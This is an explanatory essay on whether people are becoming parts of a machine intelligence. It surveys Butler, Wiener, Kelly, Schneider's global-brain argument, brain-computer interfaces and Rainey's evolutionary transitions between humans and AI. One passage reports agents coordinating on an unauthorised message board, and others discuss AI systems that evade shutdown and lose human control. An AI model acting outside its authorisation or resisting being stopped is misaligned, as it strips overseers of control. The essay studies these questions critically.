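# Whether people would become parts of a machine intelligence, and what would remain of human control

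## What it means to call people parts of a machine intelligence

The claim that people could become parts of a machine intelligence usually likens them to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. They would supply signals, labour and approvals to a large automated system whose aims they do not set. Writers have made versions of this claim since the 1860s, at first about steam-age machinery, later about encyclopaedias, electronic computers and the World Wide Web, and now about artificial intelligence (AI). Some meant it as a warning and some as good news.

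A component here means a person or device whose output a larger system uses as an input to its own processing. Being a component is not sinister in itself. A juror, for example, is a component of a court. The dispute is over what kind of system people are joining and what they can still do inside it.

### The comparison with a synapse

A synapse passes a signal from one nerve cell, or neuron, to another. In the most common kind, an electrical pulse in the sending cell releases chemicals that cross a very narrow gap and make the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength, which depends on past activity. If the sending cell repeatedly helps to set off the receiving cell, the synapse tends to strengthen, while other patterns of activity weaken it. Neuroscientists think that much of what a brain learns lies in these changes. The receiving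 cell may have thousands of synapses, and their combined effect determines whether it fires. No single synapse knows what the brain is doing or has any choice about it.

People are in something like this position in at least three ways, some closer than others. For example, a worker might label photographs for a company that trains an image-recognition model, marking whether each one contains a pedestrian. A training program compares the model's prediction with her label and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that act as synaptic strengths in an artificial neural network. Strictly speaking, she is a source of the activity that adjusts the model's synapses, rather than a synapse herself.

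*Infoporn Tap Into the 12 Million Teraflop Handheld Megacomputer* (2010), a piece on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's website, also compares a hyperlink to a synapse, because both make associations between nodes. It treats every click on a search result as a small act of programming. In this comparison, people strengthen the synapses by making or following links.

People come closest to being parts of a machine intelligence when they approve its actions. For example, an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, might stop before sending a payment and ask its user to confirm. The user is then one step in the process, and either lets the payment through or blocks it.

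The labeller, the clicker and the approver each give a small local signal and may know nothing of what the whole system does with it. The labeller may never learn whether the photographs she labelled were used for a car or a weapon. Unlike a synapse, though, she could find out, refuse the work or resign. The comparison therefore describes a role that a person can fill, and how fully she fills it depends on ordinary matters such as her pay, the time she has for each picture, what her employer tells her, and whether there is other work in town.

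### Three claims in one

People who argue over the synapse comparison are often arguing over different parts of it. It contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People take part in a large machine system.
- That system has aims of its own.
- People are subordinate within it.

Participation is the easiest to establish. Anyone whose searches help a search engine rank its results takes part in a large machine system, even if she has never thought about it.

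It is harder to say when a system has aims of its own. A thermostat steers a room towards a temperature, but a person chose that temperature. To have its own aims, in the sense that matters here, a system must keep steering towards a result that no person or group chose for it, even when people try to change its course. This could happen without anyone designing it. For example, trading programs from several firms could settle into a pattern that none of the firms intended and none could end alone. Finding out whether a system has its own aims requires watching what happens when the people who are supposed to control it want something different.

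People who are parts of a system are subordinate to it if they cannot refuse, redirect or leave it without serious loss. Subordination comes in degrees, and it shows more in people's lives than in the software. A driver who earns her whole income through one app is more subordinate than a student who rates films on another, although both send data to a company's servers all day.

In practice, one of these claims can be true where another is false. The student takes part but is nobody's subordinate. A warehouse worker whose pace a program sets may be thoroughly subordinate, even though the program's only aim is the one her employer gave it. A system that had drifted towards a goal nobody chose would have an aim of its own, but it would have no human subordinates if its users could easily abandon it. There is plenty of evidence that people participate, but it doesn't show that they are subordinate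 or that the system has an aim of its own.

### Two senses of agency

Much of the worry concerns human agency. The word "agency" can mean acting on one's own reasons (personal agency) or making a difference to outcomes (influence), and the two are easily confused. A voter in a district where one party always wins by a wide margin may think hard and vote for her own reasons without affecting the result. Someone who scrolls absent-mindedly through videos may change what a recommendation program shows to thousands of strangers without acting on any reason of her own.

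A synapse has influence but no personal agency, so people who fear becoming like one fear that they will still affect the outcome but no longer decide anything. People who fear that machines will push them aside have the opposite worry, since a person whom no system needs can still act on her own reasons, but her actions may have no effect. The remedies also differ, because more time and better information might help an approver to think again about what she approves but would not help a person whose choices no longer affect anything.

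### Butler and Wiener: people as organs of the machine

The idea began as satire. Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country, includes several chapters of a fictional treatise called "The Book of the Machines". They grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published under a false name in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863. The treatise's fictional author warns that machines are evolving faster than people and could dominate them without a will or limbs of their own, because people already build, feed and repair them. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either. The bee is looking for nectar and plays its part in the clover's reproduction without knowing it.

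Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He knew the passage and thought readers should not take it too seriously, pointing out that nobody in Butler's day understood how automatic machines behave. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) placed the danger in the people around the machine rather than in the machine itself. In the first edition he protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In the revised edition of 1954 he wrote of people whom an organisation uses "as cogs and levers and rods", and held that it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. He considered armies, corporations and large laboratories to be machines in the full sense.

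Wiener tested the point on a proposal by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. The state would then be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that a group of people would use it to tighten their control over everybody else.

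On Wiener's account, people are subordinate participants in a system that serves other people's aims. His reassurance about the machines themselves holds up less well today than his fear of their owners, because it rested on how primitive the machines of his time were. He also warned that a machine that can learn would not necessarily decide as its makers would have, and today's AI systems can learn.

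### Wells and Kelly: distributed work, central aims

The novelist Wells (1938) also looked forward to this prospect. In *World Brain*, he proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia to which every university and research institute would contribute and which specialists would continually revise. He compared it to a nervous network spreading over the globe. Its parts would be valuable because they differed. He thought twelve clerks from the morning train could tell you little more than any one of them, but twelve specialists would each add something different, like pieces of a jigsaw. The organisation "would centralise mentally but perhaps not physically", so it would not need a single home.

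That phrase marks a distinction that much later writing on networked intelligence blurs. A system can process information in millions of places at once while a few people decide what the work is for. In Wells's scheme, scholars everywhere supply the knowledge, and editorial boards select it, separate myth from fact and send out the standard text. He wanted the system to direct people "without tyranny", and he saw that its early promoters might come to treat it as their property. He offered only a weak safeguard, telling his audience that recognising this danger was halfway to averting it.

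Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, thought the World Wide Web was becoming the same kind of thing without anyone planning it. *We Are the Web* (Kelly, 2005) described a new type of thinking, part human and part machine, that had grown out of ordinary participation. His evidence for participation was strong. EBay was handling 1.4 billion auctions a year, and its users did most of the work. They photographed and listed the goods, ran the sales, and policed one another through three billion feedback comments.

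The evidence for a mind was weaker. According to the summary in The Kurzweil Library's *We Are the Web* (2005), Kelly counted a trillion "synapses" between web pages, against about a hundred times as many in a human brain, and noted that the Web was doubling in size every few years. Such a count measures only the size of a network, so it cannot show that the network has aims. A newspaper extract, Kelly's *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005), opened with the forecast that by 2015 a globe-spanning artificial consciousness would have ended the internet as people knew it. No such consciousness had appeared by then, although participation kept growing. Within months of Kelly's forecast, Stephen Talbott, a critic of computing culture, objected to this style of thought in *Where We Have Come To* (2005), complaining that internet culture confused full human capacities with the machinery's technical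 capabilities, which express only one side of them. His point applies directly to the synapse comparison, since a person looks like a switch if only her clicks are counted.

Kelly called all this a bottom-up takeover. He recalled a 1995 prediction that Fortune 500 companies would control the network within ten years, and reported that by 2005 one study had found only 40 per cent of the Web to be commercial. But his best example, Google, suggests more central control. He wrote that Google turned the traffic and link patterns from two billion searches a month into the organising intelligence of a new economy. One company wrote the ranking formula for searchers everywhere. The share of pages that are commercial is a poor measure of who sets the aims of such a system, and someone can be in charge of it even if the thinking is spread across many places.

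### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers have narrower terms for one person's role in a single automated action. Suppose a woman lets an AI agent handle her household bills, and a gas bill arrives for twice the usual amount.

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the payment but doesn't make it until she approves, so if she is asleep the bill isn't paid. With a human on the loop, the agent shows her the payment beforehand and makes it on the due date unless she cancels, so the bill is paid even if she is asleep. With a human out of the loop, the agent pays the bill, and perhaps changes her supplier as well, without giving her a chance to step in. She learns of it from her bank statement and can only complain afterwards.

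These terms describe a person's role in approving the agent's actions. They don't cover whether she understands the bill or whose aims the agent serves, which could be the gas company's if the gas company supplied it. A woman who approves forty requests before breakfast without reading them is in the loop, but she functions roughly like a synapse. Someone out of the loop may have more say over her money if she wrote her agent's instructions with care, checks the statement every month and can dismiss the agent whenever she likes.

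### Five views

Current writers disagree about which of the three claims holds, and about what comes next. Their positions fall into five broad views:

- People are becoming nodes in a global machine network: the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that those who connect themselves to highly capable AI services become part of a "global brain", a planet-wide network of people, AI systems and devices that processes information as one system.
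- People and AI may be forming a new evolutionary individual, a larger unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, as it acts on a body made up of cells whose ancestors lived alone.
- People are subordinate, but to the companies and governments that own and direct the systems.
- People can stay in command, so long as the systems respond to human reasons and somebody who understands them answers for the results, a condition known as meaningful human control.
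- Machines would replace people instead of using them, and human influence over the economy, culture and the state would shrink step by step, in what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

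## The view that people are becoming nodes in a global machine network

Susan Schneider turned the idea of people as parts of a worldwide machine into a formal argument in two lectures in Lisbon in June 2024. Earlier writers on the global brain mostly welcomed it. In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (2017), for instance, Heylighen describes the network linking people and technology as a nervous system for a planetary superorganism. Schneider, by contrast, worries that people are already exchanging signals with systems whose extent and purposes they cannot make out. She doesn't claim that the whole internet will become one mind or that a global brain would be conscious, and she doubts that people could upload themselves into one.

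### The Global Brain Argument

The argument has four premises:

- **Hyperintelligence:** AI keeps improving until at least one "hyperintelligent" system exists.
- **Global brain:** At least one such system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
- **Nodes:** People become dynamical nodes in a global brain by "wiring in" to it, through anything from a phone to a brain implant.
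- **Parthood:** If all of this happens, the people who have wired in are part of a global brain.

Schneider concludes that people who wire in become part of a global brain. She thinks the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes are already true but leaves the global brain premise undecided.

A hyperintelligent system can be either a superintelligence or a savant. A superintelligence would outdo people at everything, from mathematics to social skills. A savant far outdoes them at some things but fails at others that most adults can do. Her examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts, flatter their users' opinions and repeat the biases in their training text. Since savants count as hyperintelligent, the hyperintelligence premise is true if her description of chatbots is right. The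 premise doesn't require artificial general intelligence, which she defines as a system whose abilities match a normal person's. Engineers would have to weaken a savant's best abilities to make it match a person exactly, so machines could surpass people without first equaling them.

A node is any concrete thing that supplies sensory input to the system or computes something for it, such as a server, a microchip or a person. A one-way node, such as a camera pointed at a beach, only sends signals. A dynamical node, or d-node, also receives signals and responds to them. Someone watching short videos is a d-node because her pauses indicate what holds her attention, the platform selects the next video accordingly, and that video affects what she watches afterwards. Schneider thinks social media have already made many people d-nodes.

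The premise that people are nodes in a global brain can't be true before the global brain premise is. If no global brain exists yet, her evidence shows only that people who use TikTok are d-nodes in TikTok.

She defines a global brain as a complex adaptive system, meaning one with many connected elements that learn from experience, organise themselves to some extent without a central plan, and together behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts. Economies and bird flocks are examples of such systems. A global brain would also draw on a large share of the internet's content, have many of the human brain's capacities, such as memory, attention and prediction, and include nodes such as data centres, sensors and human users. It would be "leashed", meaning that an organisation controls it, or autonomous, meaning that it forms goals and acts on them by itself, perhaps against its owners'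 wishes and in ways they don't understand. One system could be both, if a company directed most of it while some parts acted on their own.

Schneider's main example of a system that might grow into a global brain is the services of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its search, mail, maps and translation services share data and models, and adapt to one another. She can't tell whether any existing network has gone far enough, partly because governments may have "shadow megasystems" that combine public data with secret sensors and their own supercomputers. If the premise isn't true yet, she expects it to become true within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the paper, barring unforeseen circumstances. That means by some time between 2030 and 2035.

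Secrecy is a weak reason to suspect that a global brain exists, since outsiders would see the same thing if there were none. The forecast is also far easier to meet if people still control the global brain. Alphabet's services arguably come close to the definition already, depending on how much self-organisation it requires. But their users would then be parts of a system that a company directs. That would be evidence of the company's power, and we would still need separate evidence that any machine had aims of its own.

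### Why Schneider expects people to lose agency

When parts form a new whole, they can lose some of the states they could be in before. Schneider calls this "dissolvence", a term from a 2000 paper by Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. A cell living alone can move, feed and divide whenever conditions allow. In a body, signals from neighbouring cells restrict all three, and the body gains abilities that no single cell has. Her other example is a social group, whose members give up some of the freedom they would have under anarchy and gain a community that handles information more efficiently.

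However, people can lose options without losing agency. Drivers who keep to one side of the road give up the other side, but can travel much further as a result. It matters which options a person loses and whether she can recover them by leaving, as a liver cell cannot. Schneider doesn't measure how many options people lose by joining a network, so dissolvence gives a reason to look for such a loss but doesn't show that one has occurred.

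She has more direct evidence that leaving is difficult. If an office edits its documents in Google Docs, a worker who refuses to use Google can't do her job. Google also handles about 92 per cent of searches, by Schneider's figure. This is mild subordination, since the worker could leave but would be worse off.

Schneider's account of social media is about personal agency, or acting on one's own reasons. Platforms earn more the longer people stay, so their programs promote material that stirs emotion. A rapid stream of such material, she says, engages the brain networks that deal with reward and emotion, which learn by association and without conscious effort. These networks compete with the ones people use for deliberate thought. What people learn this way is vivid and lasting, tends to confirm what they already believed, and can set groups against each other. Much of the laboratory research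 she cites is about how people remember upsetting things. This research makes her account plausible, but it doesn't show how years on a platform affect someone's judgement.

Chatbots could bring the same techniques into private conversation. Schneider imagines someone who relies on a personalised chatbot for advice and company, while the chatbot's owner uses the conversations to learn what persuades that person. She fears that people would give up their agency so gradually that they wouldn't notice.

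Even if each company kept its own AI under control, the systems might behave unexpectedly together. Schneider and co-author Kyle Kilian call this the megasystem control problem. A megasystem is a large network of connected AI services, whose parts may belong to rival companies or hostile governments. No company or government has authority over all of it. Schneider compares testing each product separately to studying one bird to explain a flock.

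Her example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, in which teams of AI players stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over their opponents. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the programmers had set the aim by rewarding the players for winning, and the players only found an unexpected way to achieve it.

The network identification problem is that people may not be able to tell which networks they have joined. One app may supply data to several overlapping networks, which each use it differently, and some of their parts may be secret. Even an expert may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends, so a d-node may not know how many global brains she belongs to. This makes it hard for her to judge whether her information is reliable, and harder to leave. For example, a woman might delete an app because she distrusts the company that made it, but still send that company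 data through her car. This seems to me the best founded of Schneider's worries, because it would arise even if no global brain ever formed.

Schneider doesn't think a global brain would have to be bad. It could warn people of epidemics and natural disasters, much as Wells hoped his encyclopaedia would inform them, but it could also let a government watch everyone. She thinks the outcome depends on regulation and on relations between states.

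### Whether being a node means much

An internet-connected home thermostat seems to meet the definition of a d-node, since it sends temperatures to a server, receives a new heating schedule, and then sends different temperatures. If so little is enough, we learn no more about people by calling them d-nodes than we learn about the thermostat. A shopper also meets the definition, because her purchases affect prices and prices affect what she buys. Shoppers were doing this long before computers existed.

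Schneider could reply that the elements of a complex adaptive system have to learn from experience. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so it might be attached to a global brain without being one of the elements that make the brain adaptive. This requirement excludes the simplest devices, but not the shopper or a thermostat that learns when its owner comes home.

She could also accept that the condition is easy to meet. Being a node would then mean only that someone participates, and any loss of agency would depend on the kind of feedback that person gets. A person who looks at an online map twice a week and a person who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day are both d-nodes, but the chatbot has far more opportunity to change its user's beliefs. Researchers could measure this kind of difference, for example by altering what some users see and comparing their later behaviour with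 that of other users. This is probably the better reply, although the word "node" then adds little to the argument.

### Whether exchanging signals makes someone a part

Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar question of whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of things he needs to remember. He always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts what he has written. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind.

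Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. One of their examples is the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat, which expands and contracts with the room's temperature. The strip and the room affect each other, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Similarly, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without being part of it.

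The objection also applies in the other direction, since a user and a recommendation program may affect each other all day without the user becoming part of the program's processing. Schneider answers that her argument doesn't depend on the extended mind, and that people can be d-nodes whether or not technology extends their minds. She suspects that using a laptop doesn't extend anyone's mind, but that a well-integrated brain implant could. Researchers are developing an artificial hippocampus, a device to replace some functions of the brain region that forms new memories. If the hippocampus is part of a person's cognitive system, it is hard to see why its replacement wouldn't be.

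This answers whether the network is part of the person, but leaves open whether the person is part of the network. Schneider counts human users among the nodes of a global brain, so the premise that people are parts of it is nearly true by definition, and a critic can reject that definition.

Schneider's best defence may be to claim only that people are parts of a system, which requires less than being parts of a mind. A trader is part of a market because her trades help to set the price, even if nobody believes that the market thinks. People are plainly parts of the global network in this sense. But calling the network a "brain" would then not imply anything about whether it thinks, and if Schneider means more by the word, Adams and Aizawa's objection still applies.

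Critics of the extended mind also point out that a healthy person who forgets her laptop can think well without it. Similarly, a video platform hardly changes when one user logs off. This doesn't prove that the user wasn't part of it, because a brain can also lose a synapse without noticeable effect. But if all the users left, the platform's program would have no new behaviour to learn from. Users are like synapses in that the platform depends on them as a group but can lose almost any one of them with little effect.

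### When a collective has aims of its own

A network could have people as parts and still have no aims. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that to be an agent, a group must have some representation of how things are, some preference about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. An agent doesn't have to be conscious, and one of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

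Groups find it harder than the robot does, because their members' opinions may not add up to a consistent view. Suppose a housing co-operative with three members will install solar panels only if its roof is strong enough and it has the money:

| | Is the roof strong enough? | Is there enough money? | Install the panels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
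| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. The co-operative could solve this by voting only on the roof and the money, and letting those results decide whether to install the panels. It would then install them although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take cases like this to show that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, and that this requires nothing beyond the members and their rules.

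A company can be an agent on this account, since it has plans, records and ways of settling disagreements. A flock of birds or a market usually isn't one. The price of wheat may move in a way that no trader expected, but the market has no goal for the price. Schneider compares the global brain to flocks and economies, which can both behave unpredictably without having an aim.

Schneider uses "agential" in a weaker sense than most philosophers do. An agential system, in her sense, acts without continuous human oversight, adapts to threats and may get round people's attempts to stop it, but it needs no beliefs or desires. This definition may be enough for safety purposes, since a network that resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not philosophers would call it an agent. Yet to get round people's attempts to stop it, a system has to detect what they are doing and act to protect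 something, which is close to what List and Pettit require of an agent. Schneider doesn't identify a global network that has kept pursuing a result despite people's attempts to change it, so the evidence is still missing on either definition.

There is recent evidence of machine collectives on a smaller scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days in July 2026 on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's summary (2026) puts their number at about 1,200. This supports Schneider's worry about unplanned behaviour among many AI systems, but it also suggests that a machine collective can form without people as parts.

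### Linking brains directly

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) is the most literal attempt to make people parts of a single network. It linked the brains of three people at a time so that they could play a game like Tetris together without speaking or moving. Five groups took part at the University of Washington, with each person in a separate room.

In each trial, a block fell towards a line with a gap in it, and the group had to decide whether to rotate the block. Two "senders" could see the gap. Each sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to choose "rotate", or at one flashing 15 times a second to choose "don't rotate". Electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm in the sender's brain. A computer then passed the decision over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the third person's head. A strong pulse made this "receiver" see a flash of light,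 which meant "rotate", and a weaker pulse produced no flash, which meant "don't rotate".

The receiver couldn't see the gap. After getting advice from both senders, eight seconds apart, the receiver signaled a decision by looking at one of two flashing lights. The senders saw the result and could advise again when the block was halfway down, so the group could correct a mistake.

The groups chose correctly in an average of 13 out of 16 trials (81.25 per cent), compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jiang and colleagues also had the software send wrong advice from one randomly chosen sender in 10 of the 16 trials. Over the session, the receivers' decisions increasingly followed the reliable sender but showed no such trend for the unreliable one.

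This looks like a synapse gaining strength, with the reliable sender as the synapse. But the receivers also had ordinary information, since a prompt on the screen showed whose advice was arriving, and after each trial they saw whether the choice had been right. Because there were so few trials, Jiang and colleagues pooled all five receivers' decisions, so their result doesn't show how well any one receiver learned.

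An earlier team had linked the brains of rats to solve problems, including a weather forecast. The rats didn't know about the task or one another's part in it, so they were in something like the position of synapses. The people in BrainNet knew what they were doing and with whom, had agreed to take part, and received pay that didn't depend on their role. They were more like a small committee, though they communicated very slowly. A direct link between brains therefore doesn't have to make anyone subordinate. *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) discusses autonomy and informed consent as ethical issues for such networks. Both would be harder to protect if, say, an employer required the link.

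BrainNet carried only one bit, a yes or no, in each exchange. Brain implants are now much faster. People using an ordinary mouse send about 8 to 10 bits a second, and several people with implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink have matched them, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage test a company needs before it can seek approval, for people with the paralysing disease ALS. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then, but the implant was still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

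China went further on 13 March 2026, when its regulator approved an implant called NEO for sale, for adults up to age 60 with severe paralysis from a spinal injury in the neck (El Cronista, *China BEATS ELON MUSK and approves the NEO brain implant*). By July a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved implant of this kind (China Daily, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026). NEO sits outside the membrane that surrounds the brain and lets the patient control an air-powered glove. One man in an earlier trial could again pick up a cup and drink from it (People's Daily, *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*), so connection to a machine gave him more influence over his surroundings.

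Musk expects people and machines to become one, but the first patient of his company, Neuralink, uses the implant to move a cursor, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. Both NEO and Neuralink's device carry commands out of the brain. The patient sees the result on a screen or in the movement of the glove, so information comes back to him through his eyes, as it does for anyone with a phone. Schneider thinks implants may remain a medical treatment, because healthy people may not want brain surgery. Her argument doesn't depend on implants, since she thinks a phone and a social media account may already be enough to make someone a d-node.

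## The view that people and AI may form a new kind of individual

Schneider holds that a person becomes part of a machine network by exchanging signals with it. Evolutionary biologists set a stricter test for when small things become parts of a larger one. The larger thing must have offspring of its own, and natural selection must act on it as a whole. Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of microbes at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, argues that people and AI could one day pass this test together.

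### How independent organisms became parts of larger ones

About two billion years ago, a single-celled organism called an archaeon swallowed a bacterium, or the bacterium invaded it, and both survived. The cells of every animal, plant and fungus descend from that pair. The archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's genes. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food.

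The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and its ability to live outside the cell. Free-living bacteria typically have a few thousand genes, but a human mitochondrion has only 37, because the rest disappeared or moved to the nucleus. In return, the bacterium gained shelter, a steady supply of food and an enormous number of descendants.

Bodies with many cells arose differently, from cells that stayed together after dividing. The green alga *Volvox carteri* is a hollow ball of about 2,000 small cells that swim and about 16 large ones that reproduce. The swimming cells never divide again, and they die once the young have left. Their genes reach the next generation only through the copies in the large cells.

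Biologists call such events evolutionary transitions in individuality. *Volvox* came from a fraternal transition, in which relatives combine. The cell with mitochondria came from an egalitarian transition, in which different kinds of organism combine and both go on reproducing. A union of people and AI would be egalitarian in this sense, but the term doesn't imply equal power, since the nucleus largely controls the mitochondria.

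In both cases the parts lost options, as one would expect from Schneider's idea of dissolvence. One biological reason the loss lasted is that the parts could then leave descendants only through the whole. A cancer cell breaks this arrangement by dividing despite the signals that normally stop it, but it usually dies with its host.

### When selection acts on a group

Natural selection acts on a population if its members differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave (their fitness) and their offspring resemble them. In a transition, groups come to meet these conditions too. They differ in ways that affect how many new groups they found, and the new groups resemble the groups that founded them. Biologists call this heritable variation in fitness at the group level.

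A loose cluster of cells can't reproduce as a cluster, and selection among clusters can't explain how they gained that ability, because it requires clusters that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the surroundings can at first provide a way for clusters to reproduce. He imagines a pond where cells need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, and the mats stay separate because the reeds stand apart. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat that resembles the one it came from.

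The mats now reproduce in a limited sense, although the cells cannot form a body. Rainey calls this kind of outside help a scaffold. If selection among the mats continues long enough, the cells may evolve their own way of founding new mats and no longer need the reeds.

Rainey reports a laboratory version by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. The wells stayed yellow, even though the green cells grew faster than the red. When the experimenters instead chose which wells to keep at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds.

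Selection among groups can thus hold back a strain that outcompetes the other within each group. But Rogers and McConnell supplied the scaffold throughout. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the further claim that the two strains could evolve ways to maintain their mixture after the scaffold is gone.

### The arithmetic of groups

In the early 1970s the American population geneticist George Price worked out how to add up selection within groups and selection between them. For groups that start at the same size, his equation is:

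Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) / w̄ + E(W × ΔZ) / w̄

Z is the share of a group's members with a given trait, and W is the group's average fitness. ΔZ is the change in Z over one generation. w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's share across that population. The first term is the covariance of W and Z, which is positive if groups with more of the trait also have more offspring. The second term is the average change inside the groups, with more weight for groups that have more offspring.

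Here is an invented example. Suppose that some people rely on an AI system for most of their decisions, and that their children do as they did. Their reliance helps everyone in the group, perhaps because the group coordinates better, but it has a cost for each person who relies on the system. A person's fitness is 1, plus the share of the group that is reliant, minus 0.2 if she is reliant herself. There are two groups of four people:

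| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant members | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Offspring of each reliant member | 1.55 | 1.05 | |
| Offspring of each other member | 1.75 | 1.25 | |
| All offspring | 6.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Reliant offspring | 4.65 | 1.05 | 5.7 |
| Reliant share before | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Reliant share after | 72.7% | 21.9% | 50.9% |

Reliance falls within both groups because reliant people have fewer children than their neighbours, but it rises overall because the group with more of it grows faster. Average fitness is 1.6 in the first group, 1.2 in the second and 1.4 for everyone. The covariance is 0.05, so the between-group term is 0.05 / 1.4, or +0.0357. The within-group term is −0.0375 / 1.4, or −0.0268. The two terms add up to +0.0089, a rise of about 0.9 percentage points.

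If the two groups never mixed or split, the reliant share would peak at about 52.8 per cent in the fourth generation and then fall. By then most people would belong to the first group, so selection would have less difference between groups to act on, while reliance kept shrinking inside both. Rainey's argument depends heavily on reproduction because selection can go on favouring the whole only if new groups keep forming that differ from one another and resemble the groups they came from.

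### Devices that pass from parent to child

People reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices don't, but Rainey points out that people could copy them for each new generation. If every child received a device carrying a copy of what was on her parents' devices, person and device would vary, reproduce and inherit as a pair. A law or custom requiring this would be the scaffold. Families in which the pairing worked well would have more children, and over generations people would come to depend on their devices as completely as the devices depended on them.

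Rainey thinks this already happens to some extent, for instance when a parent hands down a phone with its apps and subscriptions. He considers the objection that a hammer can also pass from parent to child and affect its owner's chances in life. He replies that a hammer hardly learns from its owner, whereas an AI system can adjust to her as she uses it and prompt her to act. He also fears that a government or religious group could alter what the devices pass on, to steer each new generation towards the group's goals.

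He doesn't expect whole societies to become individuals in this way. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. A beehive, by contrast, founds a new hive that takes after it.

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, moved from family devices to AI spread across whole societies in a *PNAS* opinion article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Its opening, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in a blog post, describes an AI system that has no offspring but works as a unit and lasts because it is good at coordinating people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might provide the reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. People would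 then have roughly the role that mitochondria have in a cell.

The two biologists don't think this change would necessarily be good or bad. Hochberg calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost some autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life emerged. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that both find it hard to predict whether the result would be adaptive, and that they want people to steer the process to preserve human agency.

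### Three routes, two of which lead to offspring

AI differs from the ancient bacterium in that people made it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls a transition "autogenic" when the new part comes from inside the lineage it later joins. No well-known transition between species fits this description, but transmissible cancers partly fit it. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancers that began as an animal's own cells now live as separate lineages and pass from host to host. They show that something produced inside a lineage can start to evolve by itself, although these cancers became parasites rather than partners.

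Rainey distinguishes three routes by which people and AI might combine:

| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared infrastructure | It persists and improves through updates but has no offspring | No |
| 2. Independent AI lineages | It copies itself with variations and forms lasting partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled |
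| 3. Inherited AI | Parents pass it on to their children as part of their upbringing | Yes |

Rainey places today's large language models on the first route, along with the kind of system he and Hochberg described in 2025. Such a system could still influence human evolution by changing who has the most children. Dairy farming did this by favouring people who could digest milk as adults, but it didn't turn people and cows into a single individual. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. He considers the third route, which develops his 2023 proposal, the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

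The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper explains how one could recognise such a transition and doesn't predict that it will happen. Rainey was bolder in 2023, when he called transitions between people and AI devices "imminently realizable".

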